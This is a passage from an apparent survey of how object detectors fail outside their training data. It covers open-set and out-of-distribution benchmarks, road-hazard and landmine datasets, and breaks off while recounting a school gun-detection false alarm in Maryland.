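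The accuracy of current open-vocabulary models also varies greatly between sources of images. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that finds and outlines whatever object a user names. Its score, cgF1, is roughly the product of how well it judges whether the named object is in the image and how well it outlines objects that are there. It scored 70.1 on photographs of household objects, 46.6 on driving scenes and 38.6 on video from head-mounted cameras. It scored lower on the head-camera video than on the driving scenes because it more often misjudged whether the object was present (0.62 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), although its outlines were slightly better (62.6 against 60.1).

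Scores can be even lower on aerial photographs. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3 on DIOR, a set of aerial images with 20 classes, giving it only the class names. SAM 3 reached an mAP of 11.7 out of 100, higher than four other open-vocabulary detectors. The paper attributes the low score more to errors in matching words to images than to errors in outlining objects. These models had no training on DIOR, so the result can't be compared directly with the 66 points that a COCO-trained detector gets on COCO-O, but it does show that success on drawings doesn't necessarily carry over to a new viewpoint.

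A detector's performance drop on COCO can understate its drop on other datasets. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) tested detectors after further training on a narrow task. On a measure similar to recall, one Faster R-CNN lost 30.1 points on COCO and 40.2 on OpenImages, which was collected and annotated independently of COCO.

### Do cartoons and tattoos resemble conditions of use?

Drawings matter for an image search engine or a service that filters uploads. Users often upload them, and someone who searches for "dog" may well want cartoon dogs too.

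Only COCO-O's weather domain is close to what a detector on a car or robot will encounter, and it makes up 14% of the images and a sixth of the average score. Faster R-CNN kept 67% of its COCO score in bad weather but only 44% on COCO-O overall, so the overall figure would make it look worse than it is for outdoor use. DETR's results show that the choice between two detectors can also depend on which of these scores is used. Even the weather images differ from what a dashboard camera records, because people chose which scenes of snow and fog to photograph and post on the web.

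COCO-O's scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. It counts a dog tattooed on someone's forearm as a dog, so a detector that returns no "dog" box loses recall. But a delivery robot that slows down for dogs should ignore dogs in tattoos and advertisements. A low score on tattoos might be an advantage for that robot, and its developer would need a different test that counts detections of depicted objects as errors.

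## Benchmarks of objects outside the training classes

Every annotated object in COCO-O belongs to a known class, so the benchmark cannot test how a detector responds to objects outside its training classes. Open-set detection studies that case. In 2020, *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, by Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, gave the first formal definition of the problem and the first test protocol.

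### An elephant labelled "cow"

Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, which include cows and horses but not elephants. A Faster R-CNN labeled elephants "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. RetinaNet labeled them "cow" with a confidence of 0.77.

They connect such errors to the way each design represents "nothing here":

- Faster R-CNN has a background class, but the usual procedure ignores its probability when selecting boxes, because it can exceed the probability of the correct class even on a known object.
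- RetinaNet answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and its training does not limit how confident a "yes" can be on something far from the training data.
- Early YOLO models compute an objectness score, which is supposed to be the probability that a box holds a known object. It was also high on many unknown objects.

The protocol compares a detector's precision on known classes before and after unknown objects enter the test. Wilderness impact is the relative loss:

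wilderness impact = P(known) / P(known + unknown) − 1

Here P(known) is the precision on the closed set and P(known + unknown) is the precision once unknown objects are included. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) gives an equivalent form, which divides the number of open-set errors (unknown objects detected as a known class) by the number of other detections. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes on the closed set, 800 of them correct, and 100 more on unknown objects such as elephants. Its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.73, and the wilderness impact is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

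The result depends on how many unknown objects the tester adds, since doubling them would roughly double the errors. It also depends on the confidence threshold. Hosoya and colleagues found that the ranking of several detectors changed with the threshold, both for wilderness impact and for a simple count of open-set errors. Researchers usually calculate wilderness impact at a recall of 0.8 and count open-set errors among all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, a threshold far below what most applications would accept.

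Testing a VOC-trained detector on COCO photographs has become standard, because COCO has all 20 VOC classes and 60 others. But Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-set object detection* that many VOC training photographs contain unlabelled objects from those 60 classes. The detector has therefore learned to treat some of these objects as background. Testing it on objects that never appeared in training is different and more realistic.

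### Rejecting a box or drawing one

Dhamija and colleagues define a detector's job as finding the objects it was trained on and ignoring everything else. Under that definition, a detector that was not trained on elephants should return no box for an elephant. Later work addresses two tasks. One keeps this aim and tries to reject wrong detections after the detector has made them. The other requires the detector to draw a box around the elephant and label it "unknown", so returning no box counts as a failure.

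Han (2022), in *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection*, addresses the second task, with the example of a zebra that a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN labels "horse". Joseph (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, adds a step in which the detector learns the unknown objects as new classes once someone has labelled them.

### How an OOD filter works

An OOD filter computes a score for each detection and rejects those that probably show an unknown object. It usually works on a finished detector, without retraining. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, describe the steps:

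1. The detector produces its candidate boxes, usually about 1,000 per image, and discards those below its confidence threshold.
2. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, in the designs that use it.
3. The filter computes a score for each remaining box. In the convention used here, a high score means "probably a known class".
4. Boxes that score below a second threshold lose their class label and become "unknown".

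The developer sets the second threshold by running the detector on ordinary test photographs and choosing the value that 95% of the detections exceed. The filter therefore rejects 5% of detections on ordinary photographs, including correct ones.

The simplest scores use the logits, the raw class outputs z that the head converts into probabilities. Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely class:

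MSP = max over c of exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all classes j. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

energy score = log Σ exp(z_j)

The energy is the negative of this value, and the full formula has a temperature, which is 1 here. Suppose a detector has only the classes "airplane", "bird" and "boat". A real airplane produces the logits 8, 2 and 1, and a shark produces 3, −3 and −4. The MSP is 0.997 for both, because subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score is 8.0 for the airplane and 3.0 for the shark, so a threshold of 5 would separate them.

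In a detector such as Faster R-CNN, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is close to the confidence score the detector already reports. Filtering detections by MSP therefore amounts to raising the confidence threshold, which does not remove confident errors.

Other filters use the features from which the head computes its logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a detection's features lie from the average for a known class, relative to how much the features vary within that class. The k-nearest-neighbours filter measures the distance to the most similar known examples.

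Two measures from image classification describe how well a filter separates the two groups of detections. Both treat detections on ordinary photographs as positives and detections on photographs of unknown objects as negatives:

- AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of positives kept against the share of negatives kept, as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A perfect filter gets 1 and a random one 0.5.
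- FPR95 is the share of negatives that the filter keeps at the threshold that keeps 95% of the positives. Lower is better, and a random filter gets 95%.

If a detector returns 400 boxes on photographs of unknown objects and 180 pass the filter, FPR95 is 45%. The table shows the FPR95 values Montoya and colleagues measured for VOC-trained detectors on unknown objects that resemble VOC classes. RT-DETR is a detection transformer designed to run in real time.

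| Filter | FPR95 with Faster R-CNN | FPR95 with RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.3% | 21.7% |
| Energy score | 45.5% | 97.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.9% | 10.8% |

The ranking of the three filters reverses between the two detectors. The energy score is the best on Faster R-CNN but no better than chance on RT-DETR, and the Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that the two detectors' heads learn their logits differently, but the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. A filter's published result on one detector is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

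### Faults in the common benchmark

Most work on OOD filters for detectors has used the same benchmark, introduced in 2022 with VOS, a method that trains a detector on artificial outliers. The benchmark has two sets of known classes, one from Pascal VOC and one from the driving dataset BDD100K, and its photographs of unknown objects come from COCO and OpenImages.

The benchmark depends on these "unknown" photographs containing no object of a known class. If they contain none, every detection in them is wrong, and the photographs don't need bounding-box annotations.

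Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, checked the assumption that the 1,852 OpenImages photographs contain no objects of known classes by running a detector trained on OpenImages over them. It found 220 such objects, in 104 photographs. The paper reports that these made up 12.75% of detected objects for the VOC classes and 13.77% for the BDD100K classes. A car correctly labelled "car" in such a photograph counts as an error if the filter keeps it. A better detector finds more of these cars, so more of its correct detections can be counted as errors. The affected photographs raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K, so the filters were somewhat better than their published scores.

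Montoya and colleagues inspected the photographs by hand and found more overlap. For the VOC classes, they found people or parts of people in 106 photographs and dining tables in 142. The tables were easy to overlook because the annotations named only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

The ordinary test photographs have the reverse problem. Using a pre-trained model, Wu and colleagues estimated that 16.5% of the BDD100K photographs and 8.7% of the VOC ones contain at least one unknown object, such as a camel or a penguin. A filter might, for example, be allowed to reject 50 of 1,000 detections on ordinary photographs. If 30 of the 1,000 are camels labelled "horse", correctly rejecting them uses up most of that allowance. The developer then has to set a looser threshold, which lets through more errors elsewhere.

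Odd-looking members of known classes also loosen the threshold, because a filter that rejects unfamiliar appearances will reject some of them too. When Wu and colleagues removed outliers such as birds with rare shapes or colours from the VOC photographs, the FPR95 of the k-nearest-neighbours filter fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. They recommend reporting results with and without the outliers. The result with outliers is more relevant to someone choosing a filter, because a detector should still recognise an odd-looking bird.

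A different fault concerns photographs in which the detector finds nothing. Montoya and colleagues counted these for Faster R-CNN:

| Known classes | No detection, OpenImages photographs | No detection, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 27.4% | 35.8% |
| BDD100K | 59.2% | 45.3% |

AUROC and FPR95 are calculated over detections, so photographs with no detections do not affect them. The OpenImages results for the detector trained on BDD100K therefore cover only about 41% of the photographs.

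FPR95 leaves out photographs in which the detector reports no objects. Whether these should count for or against the detector depends on the task. If the aim is only to avoid wrong labels, they are successes, and leaving them out can give the worse detector a better score. Suppose detector A makes 100 wrong detections and its filter keeps 50, while detector B makes 1,000 and its filter keeps 200. B has the better FPR95 (20% against 50%) but leaves four times as many errors. If the aim is to find unknown objects, the photographs are failures, and FPR95 does not count them.

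Wu and colleagues avoid the first problem by counting the errors that remain after filtering. They built two new sets of 1,000 photographs each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with dissimilar objects or none. A YOLOv10 trained on VOC made 946 wrong detections on the similar objects, and 443 remained after a k-nearest-neighbours filter. Across both sets and both groups of known classes, the filter removed between 44% and 60% of the errors.

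An open-vocabulary detector, YOLOE, screened the new photographs for known classes, and every picture in which it found one was discarded. Human checks were optional. The result therefore depends on a second model, as it does with DASH, the automatic search for errors in vision-language models. If YOLOE misses a car, the photograph stays in the set, and any detector that finds the car is wrongly scored as making an error.

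### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark by hand. They removed photographs with known objects, added new ones, and used the annotated boxes to determine what happened to each unknown object. FindMeIfYouCan has 7,767 photographs in three groups:

- Near objects resemble a VOC class. Examples are a zebra (horse), a fox (dog), a leopard (cat) and a laptop (television).
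- Far objects are the other non-VOC objects.
- Farther objects are unknown to a detector trained on BDD100K. A comparison of image embeddings showed that these photographs differ more from BDD100K's street scenes than the far photographs do from VOC.

Some near objects are related to a known class more by appearing alongside it than by looking like it. For example, the list pairs forks, carrots and bowls with "dining table", and clothing with "person".

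Each unknown object has one of three outcomes. The detector may draw a matching box (one with an IoU of at least 0.5) that keeps a known label after filtering, which is an open-set error. It may draw a matching box that the filter marks as unknown, or it may draw no matching box. Montoya and colleagues report the first two outcomes as shares of all annotated unknown objects, and the third is the remainder. The table gives results on the COCO photographs, with one of the better filters for each detector. GEN is a filter based on class probabilities.

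| Detector and filter | Objects | Known label | Marked unknown | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | near | 14.3% | 26.1% | 59.6% |
| | far | 8.7% | 11.0% | 80.3% |
| | farther | 2.0% | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | near | 0.9% | 22.8% | 76.3% |
| | far | 0.7% | 6.6% | 92.7% |
| | farther | 0.2% | 25.0% | 74.8% |

Both detectors miss most unknown objects, and they miss far objects more often than near ones. The same difference appears in the OpenImages photographs. The detectors also misclassify near objects as known classes more often. Both results make sense if a detector learns what an object looks like from its known classes. A zebra looks enough like a horse to get a box, and it may get the label "horse" for the same reason.

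Changing the filter affects how many objects get a known label or are marked as unknown much more than it affects how many get no box. With Faster R-CNN, between 40% and 45% of the near COCO objects got a box under every filter. MSP left 33.5% of all the near objects with a known label and marked 10.2% as unknown, whereas GEN left 14.3% and marked 26.1%. A filter cannot recover an object that the detector never boxed. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold might, as Montoya and colleagues note, but it would also add low-confidence boxes on known objects and background.

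The results for farther objects are harder to interpret because they come from detectors trained on BDD100K, while the near and far results come from detectors trained on VOC. The BDD100K detectors are also less accurate on their own classes than the VOC detectors (31.2 mAP against 48.7 for Faster R-CNN). Montoya and colleagues conclude from averages over the detectors that objects are harder to find the less they resemble the known classes. RT-DETR is an exception, marking 25.0% of the farther COCO objects as unknown but only 6.6% of the far ones. The difference between near and far is better supported because it holds for each detector.

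The older measures barely reflect these omissions. On the farther COCO objects, RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis filter has an AUROC of 99.1%, yet three quarters of the objects have no matching box. Across all the experiments, AUROC and FPR95 correlate only moderately with the share of unknown objects found.

The new measures depend on complete annotations, which COCO and OpenImages lack, so a correct "unknown" box can count as a false alarm. With Faster R-CNN and GEN, 73.8% of the "unknown" boxes in the near COCO photographs matched an annotated unknown object, compared with only 22.9% in the farther ones. Some of the unmatched boxes may also be correct. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

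### Why collections of confident errors miss this failure

A test set built from confident errors, such as NAO, cannot show how often detectors ignore unknown objects. Faster R-CNN draws no matching box on about 800 of every 1,000 far objects in the COCO photographs. A search for confident wrong labels could find at most the other 200, and every photograph it returned would be an example of the detector labeling objects too readily. The 800 ignored objects would enter the test set only if their photographs happened to contain another error.

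NAO's scoring also does not measure recall on unknown objects. Missed unknown objects, such as sharks, would therefore not affect the scores even if NAO also included photographs selected because detectors missed people or cars in them.

FindMeIfYouCan's photographs were not chosen based on a detector's errors, so they can be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs. These estimates apply to its hand-picked mix of objects, which is unlikely to match what any particular camera records.

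### Does a detector have to find everything?

Treating the ignored objects as failures assumes that the detector should have found them, which Hosoya and colleagues dispute. A detector needs a rule for what to detect and what to ignore, and for known classes the class list provides one. "Unknown" covers everything else, so the only general instruction is to find every object, and there is no agreed definition of an object. They ask whether a car's tyres, side mirrors and headlights are objects, and the answer depends on the application.

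Image classification does not have this difficulty, because a classifier only determines whether a picture shows a known class, not how many objects it contains.

The objection also affects the scores. Recall is the share of annotated unknown objects that the detector finds, and precision counts boxes on anything else as wrong, so both depend on what someone chose to annotate. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (Liang, 2023) addresses this with COCO photographs in which both known and unknown objects are annotated under COCO's labelling rules. That makes precision measurable, but it replaces the missing definition with COCO's conventions, which the detector had no way of learning.

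Hosoya and colleagues propose a narrower task. The developer trains the detector on some classes of a broad category, such as animals or traffic signs. The detector must then mark objects from the category's other classes as unknown and ignore everything outside the category. A wildlife app could flag a species it wasn't trained on without also reporting rocks and backpacks. Because the category determines which objects count as unknown, average precision (AP) can be calculated for them too.

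They compared three existing methods on this task, OpenDet (Han), ORE (Joseph) and VOS, with a simple rule applied to two ordinary detectors, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage FCOS. The rule divides the highest class score by the second highest and marks the object as unknown if the ratio is below a chosen value. The table gives the AP for unknown objects, out of 100.

| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Bird species | Traffic signs |
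|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule on FCOS | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| Ratio rule on Faster R-CNN | 34.2 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The simple rule beat all three specialised methods on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and signs. VOS may be at a disadvantage because it has no detection score for unknown objects and the researchers had to use its energy value instead.

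The 41.8 for unknown animals is not comparable with the 30.3 that the same FCOS detectors scored on known animals, because a known animal needs the right species label, whereas all unknown animals share one label. The unknown class was also large, covering about three quarters of the 96 animal classes in each test, and larger classes tend to get a higher AP. None of the methods seems good enough to use on traffic signs, where OpenDet scored 51.8 on known signs and 9.9 on unknown ones.

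The narrower task also leaves out many of the objects that detectors miss most often. Unknown members of a known category tend to resemble the training classes, as a fox resembles the dogs a detector was trained on, and detectors are more likely to box them. Good results on this task would therefore be weak evidence of how a detector responds to a fork or a rock.

### The case for the broader task

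Ammar and colleagues accept that the broad task needs a definition but argue that a single category is too narrow for uses such as driving, where an undetected or mislabelled unknown object can be dangerous. They extend the idea to several categories in OpenImagesRoad, a set of 228,153 road photographs with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. No training photograph contains an annotated unknown object, so that the detector does not learn to ignore these objects during training.

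Under an additional, more forgiving score, a helicopter labelled "airplane" counts as correct because both belong to the same broad category. A shark labelled "airplane" would still be an error. This may be a fair way to score a fox labelled "dog" if a car only needs to detect that some animal is ahead.

The two best detectors have different strengths. On photographs containing only unknown objects, OpenDet found 82.3% of the objects and had an AP of 45.4. OW-DETR++, which Ammar and colleagues developed, found 84.7% but had an AP of only 9.0, because it often labeled them as known classes. On the more lenient score, OW-DETR++ got 37.9 and OpenDet got 11.7.

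When the test also included photographs of known objects, OpenDet's AP for unknown objects fell from 45.4 to 9.3, although it still found 71.5% of the unknown objects. A likely cause is that it wrongly labelled known objects as "unknown". If so, a car that brakes for every "unknown" box would often brake for objects its detector was trained to recognise.

These recall figures are much higher than those in FindMeIfYouCan, where no combination of detector and filter marked more than about 28% of the unknown objects in any group. The classes, annotations and confidence thresholds differ, so the gap does not measure progress. However, OpenDet and OW-DETR++ learn to output "unknown" boxes during training, while the filters can only relabel boxes from a detector trained to ignore unfamiliar objects. The training task, rather than an inability to detect these objects, may therefore explain many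 of the misses.

Hosoya and colleagues' objection is persuasive if a detector must find every object, but less so if it must find only the objects that matter for a particular purpose. A car needs to react to anything it could hit, so a tyre lying in the lane needs its own box, but one on a parked car doesn't. OpenImagesRoad only partly follows such a rule, because its categories describe what an object is and not where it lies. Ammar and colleagues excluded every photograph with an annotated indoor object, including furniture, so a sofa that has fallen off a truck is unlikely to appear in their test.

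## Tests on rare road objects and unfamiliar terrain

Ammar and colleagues built their road test from OpenImages, whose photographs people took deliberately and posted online. A car's camera isn't aimed at particular objects, so the object of interest is often small, distant and surrounded by traffic. Field recordings test detectors with the sensor, viewpoint and object sizes found in actual use.

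The main early example is *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of 1,500 scenes picked from three driving datasets. To qualify, an object had to block the car's path or be about to, which excluded buildings and roadside trees. It also had to fall outside the common classes of driving datasets or be an unusual member of one. The common classes, taken from the SODA10M dataset, were pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. A dog on the road qualifies as an unknown object, and an overturned truck qualifies as a known object with an unfamiliar appearance.

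More than 90% of the 5,937 objects belong to new classes. Most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are common on real roads but missing from many class lists.

### Searching a million scenes

Most of the scenes come from ONCE, a set of about a million scenes from Chinese cities. Its cars also carried lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Li and colleagues used it to search for candidates without any annotations:

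1. Software removes the lidar points at ground level and groups the rest into clusters, each of which probably belongs to one object.
2. It projects the clusters onto the camera image and draws a box around each, leaving out those that are very small or far away.
3. A segmentation model, which labels every pixel, identifies background such as buildings and vegetation. Boxes that mostly cover background drop out.
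4. A Cascade R-CNN detector, trained on millions of similar scenes, looks for common road users. Boxes that overlap its detections drop out too.

About 10% of the scenes still had a candidate. People reviewed these and kept 1,057. They corrected the class labels and boxes, added objects the search had missed, and had two colleagues verify their work. For the other 443 scenes, from KITTI and nuScenes, they started from existing annotations of uncommon objects.

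Because of the fourth step, part of CODA consists of objects that one detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed. NAO left out this kind of error. An odd-looking cyclist, for example, normally remains a candidate only if Cascade R-CNN fails to detect it. This doesn't seem to have made the known objects especially hard for other detectors. A RetinaNet trained on BDD100K had a recall of 30.1% on known classes in the ONCE scenes and 27.5% in CODA as a whole, though the objects in the three sources also differ.

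### How far recall fell

Li and colleagues scored detectors by average recall over the usual ten IoU thresholds. Precision would have been misleading because the annotators drew boxes around only the hazards, so correctly detecting an ordinary parked car would have counted as a false positive.

| Detector and training data | Own test set | All CODA objects | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
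| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| RetinaNet, SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 28.7% | – |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% | – |
| Deformable DETR, SODA10M | 49.4% | 7.2% | 34.6% | – |
| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The best overall result was 12.8%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that reliable detection is far off. Much of the drop, however, comes from the class list. A detector trained on SODA10M learns to treat cones as background, so the test counts them as missed.

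The known classes are a better test of robustness. The SODA10M RetinaNet still fell sharply on them, from 50.7% to 28.7%. Part of the loss comes from imprecise boxes, since the same detector found 58.9% of these objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

ORE, which learns to output "unknown" boxes, found only 3.4% of the new objects, even though it had used CODA itself to calibrate its score for unknown objects, according to the paper's appendix. RetinaNet's 9.7% isn't directly comparable, because any label outside the common classes counted as a hit, including "traffic sign" for a cone.

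The BDD100K RetinaNet also had lower recall on small objects (4.1%) than on large ones (21.0%). Small objects are common in field recordings. For example, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoLID-11K*, describe the litter in more than 11,000 British dashcam images as extremely small and sparse.

Using lidar recordings, which web photographs lack, Li and colleagues also tested their own search procedure as a detector. They ran it on the KITTI scenes, which it had not helped to select. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it found 44.9% of the large objects, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. A laser beam reflects off an object such as a mattress whether or not anyone has labelled that kind of object, so an object that the camera's detector misses may still register with the car's other sensors.

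### Obstacles without names

Segmentation benchmarks offer one way to avoid defining an unknown object. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes RoadObstacle21 as covering 31 types of obstacle but treating them all as one class, and as considering only the drivable area and what lies on it. The task is therefore close to detecting anything the car could hit. The older Lost and Found set has 112 videos from the Stuttgart area with small obstacles such as cargo. Li and colleagues call its scenes artificial, so although the surroundings are real, the set can't be used to estimate how often such objects appear on roads.

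### Newer tests of rare road objects

Detectors do much better when they are trained on labelled obstacles. In *ROD-Dataset* (2026), six compact detectors trained on street obstacles each found more than 86% of the obstacles in the held-out images. Those images come from the same dataset as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would work on unfamiliar streets. It does suggest that the low recall on new classes in CODA is due more to missing labels than to objects that are hard to see. The paper also points out that average recall can be high even when the detectors miss most objects in a rare class.

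Detectors pre-trained on web-scale data still need labelled examples of rare road objects. *WorkIng* (2026) reports that three open-vocabulary models failed to recognise highway work-zone equipment when given only the class names, and that an earlier work-zone dataset produced the same finding. The comparison models had been trained on these classes, so the performance gap measures the value of that training rather than a difference in design.

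*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection, combines 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets. Annotators spent eight months inspecting every image for 90 rare classes, from wheelbarrows to firefighters, and drew more than 513,000 bounding boxes. The median box for loose objects, such as balls and shopping carts, is smaller than 28 by 28 pixels.

The SearchAD test is a search task in which a model ranks all the test images by how likely they are to contain a given class. Each ranking is scored by its average precision. NARADIO did best among models not trained on SearchAD, with a mean average precision of 14.3%. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, reached 5.3% when each image was ranked by its highest-scoring box.

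These scores are low partly because the task is so demanding. Suppose ten of the roughly 79,000 test images show a wheelbarrow, and a detector gives all ten a high score but gives an even higher score to one in every thousand of the others. Then 79 wrong images rank ahead of the first wheelbarrow. SearchAD averages the precision at each correct image, without the smoothing used for detectors. The precision rises from 1/80 at the first wheelbarrow to 10/89 at the tenth, so the average precision is only about 0.06, even though the detector would box every wheelbarrow in front of the car.

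Class names also affect the scores. Grounding DINO scored 11.9% on animals but 0.6% on people in specific roles, such as police officers and construction workers. A car needs to detect a construction worker, but for most purposes the label "person" would be enough.

Tests of vision-language models have similar limits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, used an enlarged version of CODA and marked each rare object with a red rectangle. GPT-4V scored 56 out of 100 for its descriptions, and a smaller model trained on other CODA scenes scored 78. Both models are now old, and the rectangles showed them where to look. When asked to describe whole scenes in plain text, GPT-4V tended to leave out the less conspicuous obstacles.

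*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, 2026) tested 25 video models on 1,709 driving clips in 88 categories of rare events. All the models fell well short of what Manalu considers necessary for driving. They often missed or misjudged dangers, and also described road users that weren't there.

### Landmines in Italy and the United States

A second field test, on mine clearance, includes only known classes. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detector versions from nine families to find two kinds of small mine lying on the ground, using harmless stand-ins for the mines. The paper lists the images as footage from a ground robot, although its title mentions both drones and ground vehicles.

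The detectors were trained on 22,756 images from Italy showing mines on grass and gravel. They were then tested on 3,743 separate images from Italy. The out-of-distribution test used 4,436 images from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes, camera angles and distances, and mines of varying size and colour. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Italy | United States | Share kept | US recall |
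|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR-L | 135 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 91% | 0.675 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 43 | 0.851 | 0.723 | 85% | 0.599 |
| D-FINE-L | 31 | 0.777 | 0.569 | 73% | 0.537 |
| YOLO11-L | 25 | 0.906 | 0.529 | 58% | 0.430 |
| YOLOv12-S | 9 | 0.908 | 0.470 | 52% | 0.397 |
| RT-DETR-L | 32 | 0.809 | 0.222 | 27% | 0.215 |

YOLOv12-S ranked first of the 35 detectors in Italy but fifteenth in the United States, while Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone rose from 26th to third. The Italian scores were therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for the United States.

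The mAP figures may understate the loss. About 81% of the American images contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian ones, so the detectors had fewer empty images in which to raise false alarms. RF-DETR-L's recall, which false alarms don't affect, fell from 0.805 to 0.675 at a confidence threshold chosen on Italian images. With a lower threshold, the detector would probably find more mines but also raise more false alarms.

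Larger models did not reliably do better. The American scores for YOLOv12, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.386, 0.470, 0.519, 0.456 and 0.423, but in the YOLO26 family they rose with every step in size, from 0.235 to 0.477. Lekhak and colleagues suggest that architecture and learned features matter more than the number of parameters, but they did not test this separately.

One plausible reason is that larger YOLO models have more parameters but see the same training images. Every size was pre-trained on COCO and then trained on the same Italian footage, so the extra capacity could have gone into learning details specific to that footage, such as the look of the gravel. RF-DETR's backbone had much broader pre-training, which may have helped it. Broader pre-training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Faster R-CNN did nearly as well without it.

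The training recipe may also have affected the results. Lekhak and colleagues trained all the YOLO models and RT-DETR in one software framework, with a higher learning rate than the other detectors, and none of these models kept more than 58% of its Italian score. A high learning rate can overwrite more of what a model learned in pre-training. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the training recipe from those of architecture, and each detector was trained only once, so small differences in rank mean little.

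Annotation errors had earlier made the shift look far worse. In the first version of the dataset, the labels for the two mines were swapped in the American images, so a detector that identified a mine correctly was marked wrong. Five YOLOv8 models trained on that version averaged 10.1 mAP (out of 100) on the American images. With the labels swapped back, the same predictions scored 35.0. Lekhak and colleagues then re-annotated every image by hand, and the table uses the new labels.

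A large drop remained after these corrections, consistent with an earlier drone survey cited in the paper, in which accuracy fell from 99.3% on partly familiar scenes to 71.5% on entirely new ones. But the comparison covers only one pair of countries, and terrain, vegetation, viewpoint and the mines' appearance all changed together. The 4,436 American images also come from just ten folders of video frames, so there are far fewer independent trials than images.

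### How often, and at what cost

Li and colleagues kept about 0.1% of the ONCE scenes and concluded that unusual road objects are rare. The true share of scenes with such objects must be higher, because their search missed many of them. It found fewer than half of even the large objects in the KITTI scenes.

SearchAD gives a better idea of how often rare objects appear because people inspected every image. Thirty of its 90 classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,300. Embacher and colleagues estimate that classes in CODA are often about ten times as frequent as those in SearchAD, partly because CODA contains only scenes with a rare object.

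Even these counts don't show how often drivers encounter each object. One source dataset, Mapillary Sign, supplies a quarter of SearchAD's images but 76% of the training images with caravan trailers. Without that dataset, caravans would look much rarer. To estimate how often drivers encounter one, a researcher would need recordings from a representative sample of journeys, with repeated frames of the same caravan counted once.

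The danger of missing an object is even harder to judge from an image. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) uses the driver's reaction as a guide. It contains 200 annotated dashcam videos of hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar and blowing plastic bags, with the moment the driver began to react marked in each. At that moment, most often three potential hazards were in view, and in one case 18. A later workshop, *2COOOL* (2025), continued the work. Entrants have to identify which object is the hazard, but they receive all the bounding boxes in advance, so the test can't show whether a detector would have missed an object. The driver's reaction is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a driver may brake for a harmless bag.

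Per-image scores can also misstate the danger. A detector that misses a tyre in twenty distant frames and then finds it in time to brake has poor recall but causes no harm. RF-DETR-L's recall of 0.675 doesn't mean it would miss a third of the mines in a field, because a passing robot films each mine many times. It might find nearly all of them in at least one frame, or miss the same few in every frame. A test would have to count results per mine to tell these cases apart. For a car, it would also have to record the distance and speed at the first detection.

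## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Field recordings show a detector's outputs but not how people respond to them. In a working system, someone may dismiss a wrong box within seconds or send armed police because of it. Some of the most detailed accounts of such errors concern software that searches school security video for guns. Unlike a COCO detector, a gun detector needs only one kind of label and should treat everything else in the picture as background. The two companies in the cases below don't seem to have published their models, so it is unclear how closely these resemble the detectors used in research.

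### A snack bag in Maryland

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school uses Gun Detect, made by Omnilert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates how likely it is that an object in view is a firearm, Omnilert's staff review anything above a set threshold, and approved alerts go to the school district. According to a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. Omnilert's staff approved the alert.

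The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
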